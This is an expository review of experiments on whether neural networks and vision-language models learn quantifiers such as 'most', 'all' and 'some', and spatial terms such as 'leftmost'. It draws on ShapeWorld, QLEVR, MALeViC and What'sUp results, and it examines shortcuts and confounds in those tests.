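Researchers dispute what this implies about the meaning of "most". Pietroski and colleagues argue that, in suitable conditions, people fall back on a verification procedure that reflects the word's meaning. They don't equate the procedure with the meaning, since someone who understands the word might count, pair items, ask a friend or roll dice. *Seeing What You Mean, Mostly* extends this idea by proposing that "most" involves both number and subtraction. Register, Mollica and Piantadosi object in *Semantic verification is flexible and sensitive to context* that people verify such statements differently in different contexts, which makes verification a doubtful guide to meaning.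 The same caution applies to networks, because the strategy that an experiment identifies on certain scenes might not be the one the network uses on others.

### FiLM on close ratios

Kuhnle and Copestake adapted the experiment for FiLM. They did not use the relation network because it compares every pair of image locations, which they regarded as a built-in pairing mechanism. They trained FiLM from scratch on two sets of about 500,000 statements, for 100,000 iterations each. The "full" set contained all of ShapeWorld's quantifiers and the numbers from zero to five. The "half" set contained only "more than half" and "less than half". FiLM reached 98.9% accuracy on validation statements after training on the full set and 99.4% after training on the half set.

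These results concern "more than half", not the word "most". Denić and Szymanik's *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?* points to evidence that people sometimes take "most" to mean significantly more than half. The difference can't have affected FiLM, which learned its vocabulary only from ShapeWorld, but it matters when comparing a network with people.

For the test, Kuhnle and Copestake generated scenes with just two kinds of object, such as red squares and blue squares. Each statement claimed that more than half, or less than half, of the shapes were of one kind. There were 48 configurations, each with 1,024 statements, because they combined three settings:

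- **Ratio:** one of seven ratios from 1:2 to 7:8, or a mixture of them, with at most 15 objects in a scene.
- **Arrangement:** random, paired (each object next to one of the other kind) or partitioned (one kind on each side of the image).
- **Size:** either the same range of sizes for both kinds, or smaller sizes for the more numerous kind, so that both covered the same area on average.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. In each cell, the first figure is for equal size ranges and the second for equal areas.

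| Training set and arrangement | 1:2 | 2:3 | 3:4 | 4:5 | 5:6 | 6:7 | 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, random | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 97 | 94 / 93 | 91 / 91 | 88 / 86 | 85 / 82 |
| Full, paired | 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 96 / 96 | 93 / 91 | 90 / 87 | 88 / 84 | 82 / 80 |
| Full, partitioned | 100 / 99 | 99 / 98 | 92 / 92 | 90 / 88 | 81 / 82 | 77 / 78 | 72 / 72 |
| Half, random | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 98 / 97 | 93 / 92 | 88 / 86 | 88 / 85 | 87 / 82 |
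| Half, paired | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 | 96 / 96 | 90 / 87 | 86 / 84 | 84 / 79 | 79 / 76 |
| Half, partitioned | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 | 96 / 94 | 86 / 89 | 83 / 83 | 83 / 83 | 80 / 80 |

With 1,024 statements per cell, a difference of two or three points between cells may be due to chance. In every row, accuracy falls by far more than that, from almost 100% at 1:2 to between 72% and 87% at 7:8.

Kuhnle and Copestake then tested the network trained on the full set on even closer ratios, up to 10:11, in scenes of 17, 19 and 21 objects. Its accuracy dropped to 75% at a ratio of about 1.11 in random and paired scenes, and at about 1.16 in partitioned ones. These Weber fractions are just below and just above the human value of 1.14. The similarity should not be given too much weight, since people had a fifth of a second to look and FiLM's precision presumably depends on its training.

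The more telling result is that the decline stayed gradual beyond 15 objects, the largest number in training. If FiLM had stored a separate rule for each pair of numbers, it should have failed abruptly past 15, as the small model trained on Go boards did when it had to count beyond its training range.

### What a score of 99% can hide

Both networks had near-perfect validation scores, yet they got 13 to 28% of the statements wrong at 7:8. The explanation is that close ratios were rare in the validation data. If a share s of the statements is hard, with accuracy a, and the network's accuracy on the rest is b, its overall score is

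s × a + (1 − s) × b

In a sample of 500 statements from the full set, Kuhnle and Copestake found that only about 8% involved "half". A network that guessed on all of these and got everything else right would score 0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 100% = 96%. FiLM scored 98.9%, so it got 1.1% of the statements wrong. If all of those errors were on statements about "half", FiLM would be wrong on 1.1 ÷ 8, or about 14%, of them.

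The half set has no other quantifiers to inflate the score, but its scenes usually contain many kinds of object, so one kind seldom makes up nearly half of the total. FiLM's error on the validation statements is 0.6%. If its accuracy were 80% on ratios as close as 7:8 and 100% on all others, close ratios could make up at most 3% of the statements (3% × 20% = 0.6%), and the overall score would barely depend on whether a network can handle them.

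### Is it an approximate number system?

Kuhnle and Copestake conclude that FiLM learned something like an approximate number system, with area and arrangement as secondary influences. The decline in accuracy as the ratio approaches 1:1 is consistent with this conclusion, but also with several other explanations.

Scarcity is the most obvious of these, since FiLM may do badly on close ratios simply because it saw few of them. Kuhnle and Copestake reply that accuracy would then drop suddenly, and that the network trained on the full set, which contains far fewer statements about "half", would decline more. But scarcity may not cause a sudden drop, because close ratios probably become rarer gradually. The comparison between training sets is better evidence, but the other statements in the full set also give practice in comparing quantities. In partitioned scenes, the network trained on the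 full set did decline further, to 72%, compared with 80% for the other network. In his thesis, Kuhnle concludes from the gradual decline only that FiLM learned something more sophisticated than superficial pattern matching. Training FiLM on equal numbers of all the ratios would test the scarcity explanation directly, because most of the decline should disappear if scarcity is the cause.

Covered area can't be the main cue, because equalising it never lowered the score by more than five points. Total outline length is another possible cue, since convolutional networks detect edges easily and many small shapes have more outline than a few large ones of the same total area. When the areas are equal, outline length grows with the square root of the number of objects, so at a ratio of 2:3 the outlines differ by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22. When the objects are all the same size, a ratio of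 5:6 gives nearly the same factor, 1.2. A network that compared outlines should therefore do about equally well in both cases. In random scenes, after training on the full set, FiLM scored 99% in the equal-area case and 91% in the equal-size case, so outline length doesn't explain its success either.

Other kinds of noisy comparison are harder to exclude. Because of the limit of 15 objects, each ratio in the main test from 4:5 onwards occurs with only one pair of numbers. The two numbers always differ by one, while the total rises from 9 to 15. The test therefore can't separate the effect of a closer ratio from the effect of having more objects.

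Suppose, for instance, that FiLM counted objects but had a small, independent chance of missing or double-counting each one. Its typical error would grow with the square root of the total, whereas Weber's law requires error to grow in proportion to the number. The table compares both predictions with FiLM's accuracy in random scenes with equal size ranges, after training on the full set. Both predictions are set to match FiLM's accuracy at a 4:5 ratio.

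| | 4:5 | 5:6 | 6:7 | 7:8 | 9:10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM (%) | 94 | 91 | 88 | 85 | about 75 |
| Error proportional to number (%) | 94 | 90 | 86 | 83 | 77 |
| Error proportional to square root (%) | 94 | 92 | 90 | 89 | 86 |

Weber's law and independent counting errors predict FiLM's accuracy equally well for ratios up to 6:7. At 9:10, only Weber's law comes close, but those scenes have 19 objects, more than FiLM saw in training, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy. A cleaner test would keep the ratio at 4:5 and compare scenes split 4 to 5 with scenes split 8 to 10. Weber's law predicts the same accuracy for both, while independent counting errors predict higher accuracy for the larger scenes.

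Even a perfect fit to Weber's law wouldn't prove that FiLM represents number because, as Kuhnle and Copestake note, the law also holds for approximate systems that deal with continuous quantities. They take this as a reason to doubt that FiLM pairs objects, since a continuous quantity has no separate items to pair.

The results for the different arrangements give little support for pairing. As pairing predicts, the network trained on the full set found partitioned scenes harder than random ones. But pairing also predicts that paired scenes would be the easiest, and they were no easier than random ones. FiLM trained only on scenes with random placement, so partitioned scenes may have been harder because they were unfamiliar.

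In *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of 'Most'*, O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld found that networks other than FiLM were also sensitive to the ratio of the two sets. They trained a CNN and a recurrent attention model, which looks at an image in several steps, directly on the task used by Pietroski and colleagues. The type of image affected both networks in a subtly different way from people.

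Together, these experiments support the claim that FiLM compares quantities with limited precision and doesn't rely mainly on area. Results on statements about "half" alone can't establish whether it has a general sense of number that it could use for other tasks.

### Scores for each quantifier

Kuhnle later compared five networks on all of ShapeWorld's quantifiers. The relation network did best, with about 88% accuracy. FiLM reached 83 to 84% after 200,000 iterations, down from the 97.7% it scored in 2018 with different settings and an older version of the generator. The table gives the accuracy for each quantifier, in per cent.

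| Statement contains | CNN+LSTM | Stacked attention | Relation network | Multimodal core | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 79 | 86 | 92 | 89 | 89 |
| a quarter | 71 | 75 | 86 | 82 | 80 |
| a third | 68 | 74 | 85 | 82 | 81 |
| half | 73 | 79 | 89 | 85 | 84 |
| two thirds | 75 | 79 | 91 | 85 | 85 |
| three quarters | 80 | 83 | 91 | 89 | 87 |
| all | 87 | 91 | 97 | 94 | 93 |

"All" is the easiest quantifier for every network, which makes sense because a single square of another colour refutes "all squares are red". "No" is easy for a similar reason. Networks could do well on both without comparing the sizes of two sets, so success on them is not enough to show that a network has learned quantifiers.

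Fractions do require such a comparison, and "a quarter" and "a third" are the hardest for all five. Oddly, "three quarters" is much easier than "a quarter". If three quarters of the squares are red, a quarter are not, so the two require equally precise comparisons. The generator may have paired "a quarter" with closer cases, so the order doesn't necessarily reflect how hard each word is to learn.

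"Exactly" was again the hardest modifier, or tied for hardest, with scores from 66% for CNN+LSTM to 86% for the relation network. "At most" was the easiest for all five models, with scores from 82% to 93%.

The relation network leads here, although it only matched FiLM on number statements. It compares every pair of image locations, which may help when a statement is about the relative size of two sets. The scores don't show whether the network pairs objects, and Kuhnle didn't repeat the test of close ratios and arrangements with it.

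FiLM may have done worse than before partly because shapes could overlap in the thesis data. When Kuhnle and Copestake had earlier tried to train it on overlapping shapes in the half set, it showed no clear improvement over 50,000 iterations. The network in the thesis did learn, so overlap doesn't make learning impossible.

Other researchers had already found that networks can learn simple quantifiers. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) review this work in *VAQUUM*. In 2016, Sorodoc and colleagues trained networks to learn "no", "some" and "all" from images of coloured circles, without an explicit counting system. They later extended this to photographs and added "few", which they defined as less than 17%. In 2017, Pezzelle and colleagues found that models need different mechanisms for exact numbers and for quantifiers. Their finding agrees with the idea that a network can judge a proportion without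 counting.

### QLEVR

CLEVR has no quantifier questions, so Li and Søgaard (2022) built *QLEVR*, a similar data set that focuses on them. It has 100,000 rendered images and about a million true-or-false questions covering 27 quantifiers, including "most", "some but not all", "at least" with a fraction, and "all but" with a number. Each image shows a desk with one to five coloured areas, each with up to ten objects, and up to twelve more objects elsewhere on the desk.

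The questions are much harder to parse than ShapeWorld's statements. Most have 30 to 40 words, and they contain one to four quantifiers. One asks whether all except at least two of the cyan metal cubes in the areas behind and to the left of a black wooden rectangle are larger than at most seven cubes.

Li and Søgaard trained two networks that use the image, CNN+LSTM and MAC, and two that receive only the question, an LSTM and the pretrained language model BERT. Always giving the most common answer for each question type scores 50%. The table shows some of their results, in per cent.

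| Question contains | LSTM, text only | BERT, text only | CNN+LSTM | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some | 58.2 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| all | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.7 | 61.3 |
| most | 61.7 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| exactly (a number) | 62.6 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| more than (a number) | 65.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| fewer than (a fraction) | 67.6 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 71.6 |
| no ... except | 78.4 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
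| Overall | 64.6 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 66.5 |

MAC, which had reached 98.9% on CLEVR, beat BERT by only 0.7 points. With 150,000 test questions, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen, but seeing the image hardly helped. Most of the lead over guessing must come from cues in the text. Li and Søgaard suspect the same cue as in CLEVR, namely that questions with more detailed descriptions are more likely to have the answer "false".

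They also conclude from lower accuracy that quantifiers without a number, such as "all", "most" and "some", are harder to reason with. But the text-only models, the LSTM and BERT, also score lower on these quantifiers, so the low scores probably mean that the questions contain fewer cues to the answer. The difference between MAC and BERT is more informative. It is 0.4 points for "most" and 2.8 points for "fewer than" with a fraction, which suggests that MAC extracted a little information about proportions from the images.

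Li and Søgaard suggest that the image helped so little because the features from the pretrained ResNet-101 contain little information relevant to counting in complex scenes. FiLM's failure to learn ShapeWorld's quantifiers from pretrained features supports this. However, FiLM answered 94% of CLEVR's counting questions correctly with features from the same ResNet. The features can evidently support counting in CLEVR's scenes, which have at most ten objects, but QLEVR's scenes can have up to 62. Both networks represent an image as a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so QLEVR's objects are more likely to share a cell.

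The long questions could contribute just as much to the low scores, since better image features don't help a network that misreads the question. QLEVR comes with scene graphs, so researchers could test the two explanations by training a network on exact lists of objects instead of images. If it still did no better than BERT, the image features would not be the main problem. Until someone makes this comparison, QLEVR's low scores are very weak evidence about whether networks can learn "most".

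### Vague quantifiers in vision-language models

Words such as "many" have no fixed threshold, so testing how pretrained VLMs use them requires comparing their answers with people's judgements. Wong and colleagues collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people of how accurately statements such as "There are many apples in the image" described photographs. The 1,089 photographs showed between 2 and 100 objects of the relevant kind, and the statements used "few", "a few", "some", "many" or "a lot of". These statements are closer to vague number statements than to statements with "most", because they don't compare one set with another.

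People's ratings depended mainly on the number of objects and only weakly on the area the objects covered and their usual size in real life. Wong and colleagues compared these ratings with five models in three ways. They measured how likely each model was to give each statement as its answer, asked it to rate the statement from 0 to 100, and had it choose the best statement from a list.

The methods gave different results for the same model. The probabilities Molmo gave to statements with "many" had a correlation of −0.17 with people's ratings, so they tended to be higher where people's ratings were lower. When Molmo chose from a list, the correlation was 0.28. LLaVA-OneVision was more consistent. Its correlations for the five quantifiers ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 for probabilities and from 0.19 to 0.45 for choices. However, its human-like pattern disappeared when the prompt asked it to describe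 the image in general rather than the amount.

When asked for ratings, two models mostly failed to give a number, and the others gave mostly extreme values. The two LLaVA models accepted "some" however many objects there were, which fits its logical meaning, whereas people followed ordinary usage and rated it lower as the number rose. A claim that a VLM understands "many" or "some" should therefore specify how researchers obtained the model's answers and whether they compared them with logic or with human judgments.

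### "All" and "some"

In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) tested ten VLMs on quantifiers with clear truth conditions. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, for example one with only blue cubes and one with blue and orange cubes, then checked each pair by hand and kept 140. They wrote 840 questions about these pairs, such as "Are all cubes in the image blue in color?", and 900 text-only questions that gave the numbers in words.

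Many of the models did badly when the right answer to an "all" question was "yes", often scoring at or below chance, especially on the text-only questions. The same models correctly answered "no" when none of the objects had the colour in question. Padmanabhan and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards "no". Poor object recognition can't fully explain the problem, since it was worse without images.

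An average over all the questions would partly hide this bias. Four of the six question types use "all", and the right answer to three of them is "no". The other two use "some", and the right answer is always "yes". A model that answered "no" to every "all" question and "yes" to every "some" question would score 83% without using the image. High scores on "some" are weak evidence because the test has no "some" questions about a colour that none of the objects has.

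Only the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL were almost perfect on every type of question, with images and without. This is good evidence that they follow the truth condition for "all", since they had to answer "yes" to one picture and "no" to a nearly identical one.

Padmanabhan and colleagues then tested whether these two models also draw different conclusions from the two words. They attributed an invented property to all bears, to some bears or simply to "bears", showed a picture of a bear, and asked whether this bear had the property. The models were most likely to answer "yes" after "all", less likely after plain "bears" and least likely after "some". Adults and children from the age of four show the same order. The models can't have learned this order from the invented properties, so it must come from the form of the statement. In the 8B model's middle layers, statements with "every" were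 close to those with "all", and statements with "certain" were close to those with "some", which suggests that the model groups these words by meaning as well as form.

### How models and people use "most"

Montero and colleagues tested "most" with images of 100 objects, a mix of black squares and white circles. They asked 240 people and five models to complete a statement about the squares with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", or the equivalents in five other languages. They also asked for the approximate percentage of squares, which helps to show whether a model misestimated the proportion or estimated it well but chose an unsuitable word.

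The thinking models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, estimated proportions almost as people did. The instruct models, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2, tended to give percentages that were too low when more than half the objects were squares. This fits VLMs' tendency to underestimate large numbers.

GPT-4o chose "most" at almost every proportion, including ones that it had itself estimated at below 50%. Poor estimates don't fully explain this, because the word contradicted the model's own estimates even if those were wrong. This is stronger evidence against a learned truth condition than a wrong answer about a close ratio, which imprecise vision alone could cause.

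The thinking models came closer to the truth condition but still differed from people. People used "most" most often when they estimated the share of squares at 91 to 100%, while the thinking models used it most often at 51 to 70%. ShapeWorld would count "more than half" as true in both ranges, so it could not detect this difference. Part of the difference may arise because people were not offered "all" or "almost all", which left them little choice but to use "most" for the highest proportions.

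People and thinking models differed significantly in how their use of "most" changed with the proportion in Russian and Catalan, but not in English, Greek, Spanish or Italian. Across the languages, "some" and "many" generally caused more trouble than "most". This is surprising for "some", because it has the simplest truth condition of the four quantifiers and children master it earlier than "most".

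## Testing relations and superlatives

"Most" compares two groups, while relations and superlatives compare single objects by position, size or shade. The evidence conflicts on whether networks learn them. In 2018, FiLM scored 51 to 53% on relational, comparative and superlative statements, where guessing gives 50%. In 2019, FiLM and the relation network both reached about 97% on positional comparatives and superlatives, such as "The left square is red" and "The leftmost circle is green."

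### Two set-ups with opposite results

Kuhnle and colleagues ran the 2018 experiment. The 2019 results are in Kuhnle and Copestake's *What is needed for simple spatial language capabilities in VQA?* and, in more detail, in Kuhnle's thesis. Both experiments trained FiLM on 500,000 ShapeWorld examples for each kind of statement, but they differ in many other ways.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparatives and superlatives | position, distance, size, shade | position, distance |
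| Relational statements | position, distance, size, shade, same or different shape or colour | position, distance, "behind", "in front of" |
| Overlapping shapes | no | yes |
| Image network | six layers, giving a 16 by 16 grid | three layers, giving an 8 by 8 grid |
| Question network | 4,096 units | 512 units |
| Iterations | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| ShapeWorld generator | older version | newer version |

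Training length can't explain the conflict. In the 2019 experiments, both networks had almost solved the comparatives and superlatives after 60,000 to 80,000 iterations, and the 2018 run was longer. Overlap can't explain it either, because only the 2019 scenes had overlapping shapes, which make learning harder. In the 2018 experiments, FiLM scored 55.2% on number statements when shapes could overlap and 99.6% when they couldn't.

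The wider range of relations in 2018 is a more plausible cause, but FiLM still learned nothing when Kuhnle and colleagues trained it on subsets of the relational statements, such as only the spatial ones. They don't report this check for comparatives and superlatives, so the mixture of position, size and shade may have been the obstacle there. Size and shade aren't too hard in themselves for FiLM, which scored between 86 and 89% on statements about them in the thesis.

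The 2018 network had enough capacity to learn the relational statements, since it reached about 95% on them after first learning simpler ones. When trained on them from scratch, it never started learning, and a fairly small change in the settings or the data might be enough to start it. The image network, the question network and the generator version therefore all remain possible explanations, and no experiment separates them.

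A plausible mechanism, at least for the image network, is the limited reach of its convolutions. Each of FiLM's four convolutional layers combines a location with its immediate neighbours, so by the last layer a location has information from an area of 9 by 9 cells. Around a location near the centre, that area covers the whole of an 8 by 8 grid but little more than half the width of a 16 by 16 grid, so FiLM may take longer to learn to compare two distant shapes on the larger grid. Training the 2019 network with a finer grid would test this.

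### Coordinates, convolutions and early fusion

The 2019 comparison used Kuhnle's unified settings, so the networks differed mainly in how they combined image and question. The multimodal core processes each image location separately and adds up the results. It scored 78% on comparatives and 85% on superlatives, well below the 97% of FiLM and the relation network. Stacked attention was hardly better than CNN+LSTM.

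Kuhnle and Copestake noticed that the two best networks were the only ones with a coordinate map, which adds each location's horizontal and vertical position to its features. Without the map, a layer that processes one location at a time receives much the same features for a red circle on the left as for one on the right, and the position is largely lost once the network adds up the results for all locations. With the map, the layer receives position as a feature, just as it receives colour. Kuhnle and Copestake therefore added the map to the networks that lacked it and removed it from those that had it.

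| Network | Coordinate map | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal core | added | about as good as the relation network with its map |
| Stacked attention | added | close to the best networks on superlatives, 91% on comparatives, no gain on relational statements |
| CNN+LSTM | added | almost 10 points better on superlatives |
| Relation network | removed | much worse, about level with the multimodal core without a map |
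| FiLM | removed | virtually no change |

These results suggest that the relation module was not responsible for the relation network's success. The module processes every pair of locations, or 4,096 pairs on an 8 by 8 grid, while the multimodal core processes only the 64 single locations. Yet the two networks performed about the same as each other, well with the map and badly without it. Processing pairs also roughly doubled the training time, from two or three hours per 100,000 iterations to five or six.

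A network could tell whether the leftmost circle is green by adding up weights, without comparing pairs of circles. Suppose it gives each column of the grid a weight, from 10,000,000 for the first column down to 1 for the eighth, with each weight a tenth of the one before. It then adds up the weights for green circles and, separately, for all other circles. A green circle in column 3 contributes 100,000, while red circles in columns 4 and 6 together contribute 10,100. The green total is larger whenever the leftmost circle is green, unless another circle shares its column. The multimodal core could compute these totals once it has the coordinates, but nobody has shown that it does.

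FiLM doesn't need the coordinate map. Kuhnle and Copestake suggest that it gets positions from its convolutions, which combine neighbouring locations and can therefore register which object is to the left or right of another. To test this, they replaced the multimodal core's single-location layers with convolutions. This helped only when the question also controlled the image features through FiLM's scales and offsets. With both changes, the network learned faster than the version with coordinates and did about 4 points better on relational statements.

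CNN+LSTM normally combines the question with the image only after merging all image locations into one vector. Adding the question earlier made no difference by itself, even with a coordinate map. Convolutions with scales and offsets raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. With all of these changes except the map, the baseline reached about 93% on comparatives, 94% on superlatives and 70% on relational statements, almost as good as FiLM. This makes sense, because if a statement is about circles, the network has to receive that information before it discards the locations of the shapes.

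The ablations identify two ways to give a network position information, but they don't show how the network uses it. A coordinate map would also help a network that only checks whether the left half of the image contains a green circle.

### Why "left of" was harder than "leftmost"

No network did better than about 77% on relational statements such as "A square is to the left of a circle", although these seem to need the same kind of comparison as "The leftmost square is red." FiLM reached 77% after only 50,000 iterations and then stopped improving. The relation network ended at 74%.

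The words for the two objects mattered more than the relation between them. FiLM was right on 95% of statements like "A red shape is above a blue shape", but only about 66% of those like "A square is above a circle." Statements with comparatives and superlatives never mention two different shapes in this way, which is probably the main reason they were easier.

Kuhnle found the same weakness in statements with no real relation at all, such as "A square exists besides a green shape." These are true whenever both objects are in the scene. FiLM's overall accuracy was about 87%, and it depended strongly on which attributes the statement mentioned:

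| Mentioned in the statement | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Colours only | 100 |
| One shape, two colours | 94 |
| One shape, one colour | 88 |
| Two shapes, two colours | 88 |
| Two shapes, one colour | 81 |
| Shapes only | 75 |

A low score on "A square is to the left of a circle" is therefore poor evidence that a network hasn't learned "left of", because it may have failed to distinguish the two shapes. It is unclear why two shapes should be so much harder than two colours, since FiLM recognised shapes fairly well when it had only one description to check.

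The average of 77% is also too low to show that FiLM compares positions. In a scene with one square and one circle, a network could score about 80% by accepting "The square is to the left of the circle" whenever the square is in the left half. Since ShapeWorld requires the horizontal distance to exceed the vertical one, the shapes in true statements tend to be far apart horizontally. The left-half rule would therefore be right on about 85% of true statements and 75% of false ones.

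Kuhnle reports that all the networks did 7 to 11 points better on true statements, which fits this shortcut. But a network that compared positions, with some error, would also do better on true statements if their shapes were further apart. The 95% on statements that mention only colours is better evidence, because it is well above what the left-half rule should achieve. FiLM therefore probably compares positions when it can identify the two objects the statement is about.

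### Same or different, bigger or darker

Kuhnle also tested relations that don't involve position. For statements such as "A square is the same colour as a circle", the relation network reached 91%, while stacked attention, the multimodal core and FiLM scored between 72 and 76% and CNN+LSTM 69%. Comparing pairs of locations does seem to help here. Coordinates can't explain the lead, because FiLM also uses them and did no better than the multimodal core, which doesn't use them. "Same" may suit the relation module because no fixed feature identifies the right objects. For example, a red square makes the statement true only if there is also a red circle.

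Every network found "different" easier than "same", by 5 to 13 points for shape and 3 to 5 points for colour.

The networks did better on statements about size and shade, such as "A red shape is smaller than a green circle" or "A square is darker than a green circle", than on spatial ones. The relation network and the multimodal core scored 93 to 94%, two others were 5 to 7 points lower, and CNN+LSTM reached 75%. Size statements compare objects of the same shape, and shade statements compare objects of the same colour, so each names the shared attribute only once. They may have been easier because there was less to keep track of. Every network found size easier than shade, by 3 to 5 points for the two best and by more than 20 for CNN+LSTM. The networks did no better on "bigger" than on "smaller", or on "darker" than on "lighter".

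### What 97% on "leftmost" shows

A network might judge a superlative without comparing the whole set. For example, it might judge "the leftmost circle is green" by looking for a green circle in the left half of the image. Suppose the image is 100 units wide, with a green circle at 60, a red circle at 75 and a yellow circle at 90. The statement is true, but the network rejects it because the green circle is in the right half. If the circles are at 10, 25 and 40 instead, "the leftmost circle is red" is false, but the same shortcut accepts it because the red circle is in the left half.

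If scenes are random and every false statement names the colour of one of the other circles, the shortcut is right 75% of the time with two circles, 78% with three and 79% with four. A score of 97% is far above that, so FiLM and the relation network can't have relied on the shortcut alone. But if a false statement names a colour that none of the circles has, the network only needs to check whether there is a green circle, not where the circles are. The number of false statements of this kind is therefore important, but Kuhnle doesn't report it.

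Another problem is that most superlatives in these data probably compare only two objects. ShapeWorld draws shapes at random from eight kinds, so about 78% of seven-shape scenes with at least two circles should have exactly two. With two circles, "leftmost" means the same as "further left". A network could compare the named circle with one other circle, chosen at random, and accept the statement if the named one is further left. It would always be right with two circles and right 87.5% of the time with three. Its overall accuracy in seven-shape scenes would be about 97%, the same as the measured score.

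There is some evidence that the networks do more than this. They also scored about 97% on comparatives, where there are always exactly two candidates, so they make some mistakes even when a single comparison is enough. If they compared only one pair on superlatives, their accuracy there should be about 3 points lower than on comparatives, and it wasn't. This argument is indirect and assumes that the two data sets are otherwise equally hard.

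A direct test would use scenes with four or five circles, all in one half of the image, and make every false statement name the colour of another circle, preferably the second from the left. Johnson and colleagues applied a comparable control to CLEVR's relations by removing the questions that a network could answer from half of the image. Kuhnle and Copestake report no such control for "leftmost", and there doesn't seem to be a published one.

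Some generators do the opposite. *GRAID* (Elmaaroufi, Lai and colleagues, 2025) generates questions about street photographs from the outlines of labelled objects. It asks about the rightmost object only if that object lies entirely in the right half of the image. This avoids odd questions, but it also means that the correct answer always fits the position shortcut. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) offers a better basis for a control. Its generator asks separately whether an object is in the left half of the picture and whether it is to the left of another object, so a researcher can pair the questions and look for cases where the answers conflict.

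### "Big" and "small" in context

CLEVR treats "large" as a fixed label, but whether people call something big depends on what surrounds it. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, built a data set called MALeViC to test this. Each image has five to nine shapes with one of ten areas, from 30 to 120. An object counts as big if its area is above a threshold:

T = Max − k × (Max − Min)

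Max and Min are the largest and smallest areas in the comparison class, and k is about 0.29, which an earlier study found to fit people's use of "tall". For rectangles with areas of 40, 60, 80, 90 and 100, the threshold is 82.6, so the one with an area of 90 is big. If the largest area is 120 instead of 100, the threshold rises to 96.8, and the same rectangle is small. Pezzelle and Fernández varied k slightly from scene to scene because people disagree about borderline cases. A model that applied the rule perfectly with k fixed at 0.29 would therefore score only 97%.

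The researchers trained three networks on 16,000 examples for each task and averaged the test accuracy over three runs. In the two hard tests, the networks never had to judge the biggest or smallest object in the comparison class, so treating "big" as "biggest" no longer worked. Figures are in per cent.

| Statement | CNN+LSTM | Stacked attention | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... is the biggest triangle", only triangles in the scene | 80.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
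| "... is a small square", only squares in the scene | 54.6 | 93.1 | 85.5 |
| "... is a big object", several kinds of shape | 54.9 | 94.0 | 93.3 |
| "... is a big rectangle", several kinds of shape | 55.1 | 77.5 | 87.9 |
| "... is a big object", hard test | 53.3 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| "... is a big rectangle", hard test | 46.2 | 47.8 | 65.1 |

FiLM's 99.9% on "biggest" helps narrow down why the 2018 and 2019 results conflict. Pezzelle and Fernández used the original FiLM code and only 10,000 iterations, and they found little difference between pretrained image features and raw pixels. So neither the original design nor the superlative form can explain why FiLM failed to learn in 2018. However, they tried 16 combinations of settings for each task, and their scenes were simpler. With only triangles in the image, the network doesn't have to identify which objects to compare.

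The score also doesn't prove that FiLM compared the objects. Pezzelle and Fernández created the false statements by swapping "biggest" and "smallest", so the object described was always either the biggest or the smallest. A network could accept "biggest" whenever that object's area is 80 or more, without looking at the other objects. They left out objects with areas of 30 and 120, whose size alone would have settled the answer, but the size of the remaining objects is still a cue. If areas are random, the fixed cut-off is right about 95% of the time in scenes with five objects and more than 99% of the time in scenes with nine. FiLM and stacked attention beat it only by a small margin.

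The hard tests are more informative. On "big object", FiLM and stacked attention lost only 6 to 8 points. Some loss was inevitable because the remaining objects are closer to the threshold, and a fixed k would score only 92% on this test. Both networks seem to have learned something like the threshold for a whole scene.

Applying it to part of the scene was much harder. Stacked attention fell from 77.5% to below chance, so its earlier score must have come from shortcuts. It tended to classify objects as small whatever their size. FiLM kept some of its ability, averaging 65% and reaching 73% in its best run. Most of the errors in that run were on objects near the threshold, as one would expect from a network that has roughly the right rule.

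In a final experiment, Pezzelle and Fernández trained the networks only on "big" circles and rectangles and "small" squares and triangles, then tested them with the adjectives swapped. FiLM's accuracy fell from 84.9% on the familiar combinations to 15.3% on the new ones. This is far below chance, so its errors were systematic. FiLM had learned to classify statements about circles as true when the circle was large, regardless of the adjective.

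Pezzelle and Fernández conclude that the networks lack an abstract meaning for "big" that they can combine with any noun, which children have by age four. The result shows that FiLM didn't learn one here, but the training data didn't require it to, because the noun always determined the adjective. A fairer test would withhold only "big square" and keep "small square", "big circle" and "small circle" in training. FiLM would then have to use the adjective to get the circles right.

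### Left and right in vision-language models

Pretrained VLMs were bad at simple spatial relations until recently. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) built three tests of such relations in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* One, What'sUp, consists of photographs of the same objects in different arrangements, so a model can't rely on where such objects usually are. All 18 models they tested did poorly. BLIP, which was close to human accuracy on a popular set of questions about photographs, scored 56% on the new tests.

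Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested ten newer VLMs on What'sUp and on synthetic scenes with two or three coloured shapes. They asked questions in pairs. Within a pair, either the two objects swap places in the scene, or the scene stays the same and the question swaps their roles, from "Is the circle to the left or right of the square?" to "Is the square to the left or right of the circle?" Both swaps change the right answer, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

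| Model | Synthetic scenes | What'sUp | What'sUp, roles swapped | What'sUp, places swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.6 | 85.4 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 99.2 | 88.9 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 100 | 84.5 | 72.9 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 94.3 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 100 | 96.3 | 94.3 | 92.2 |

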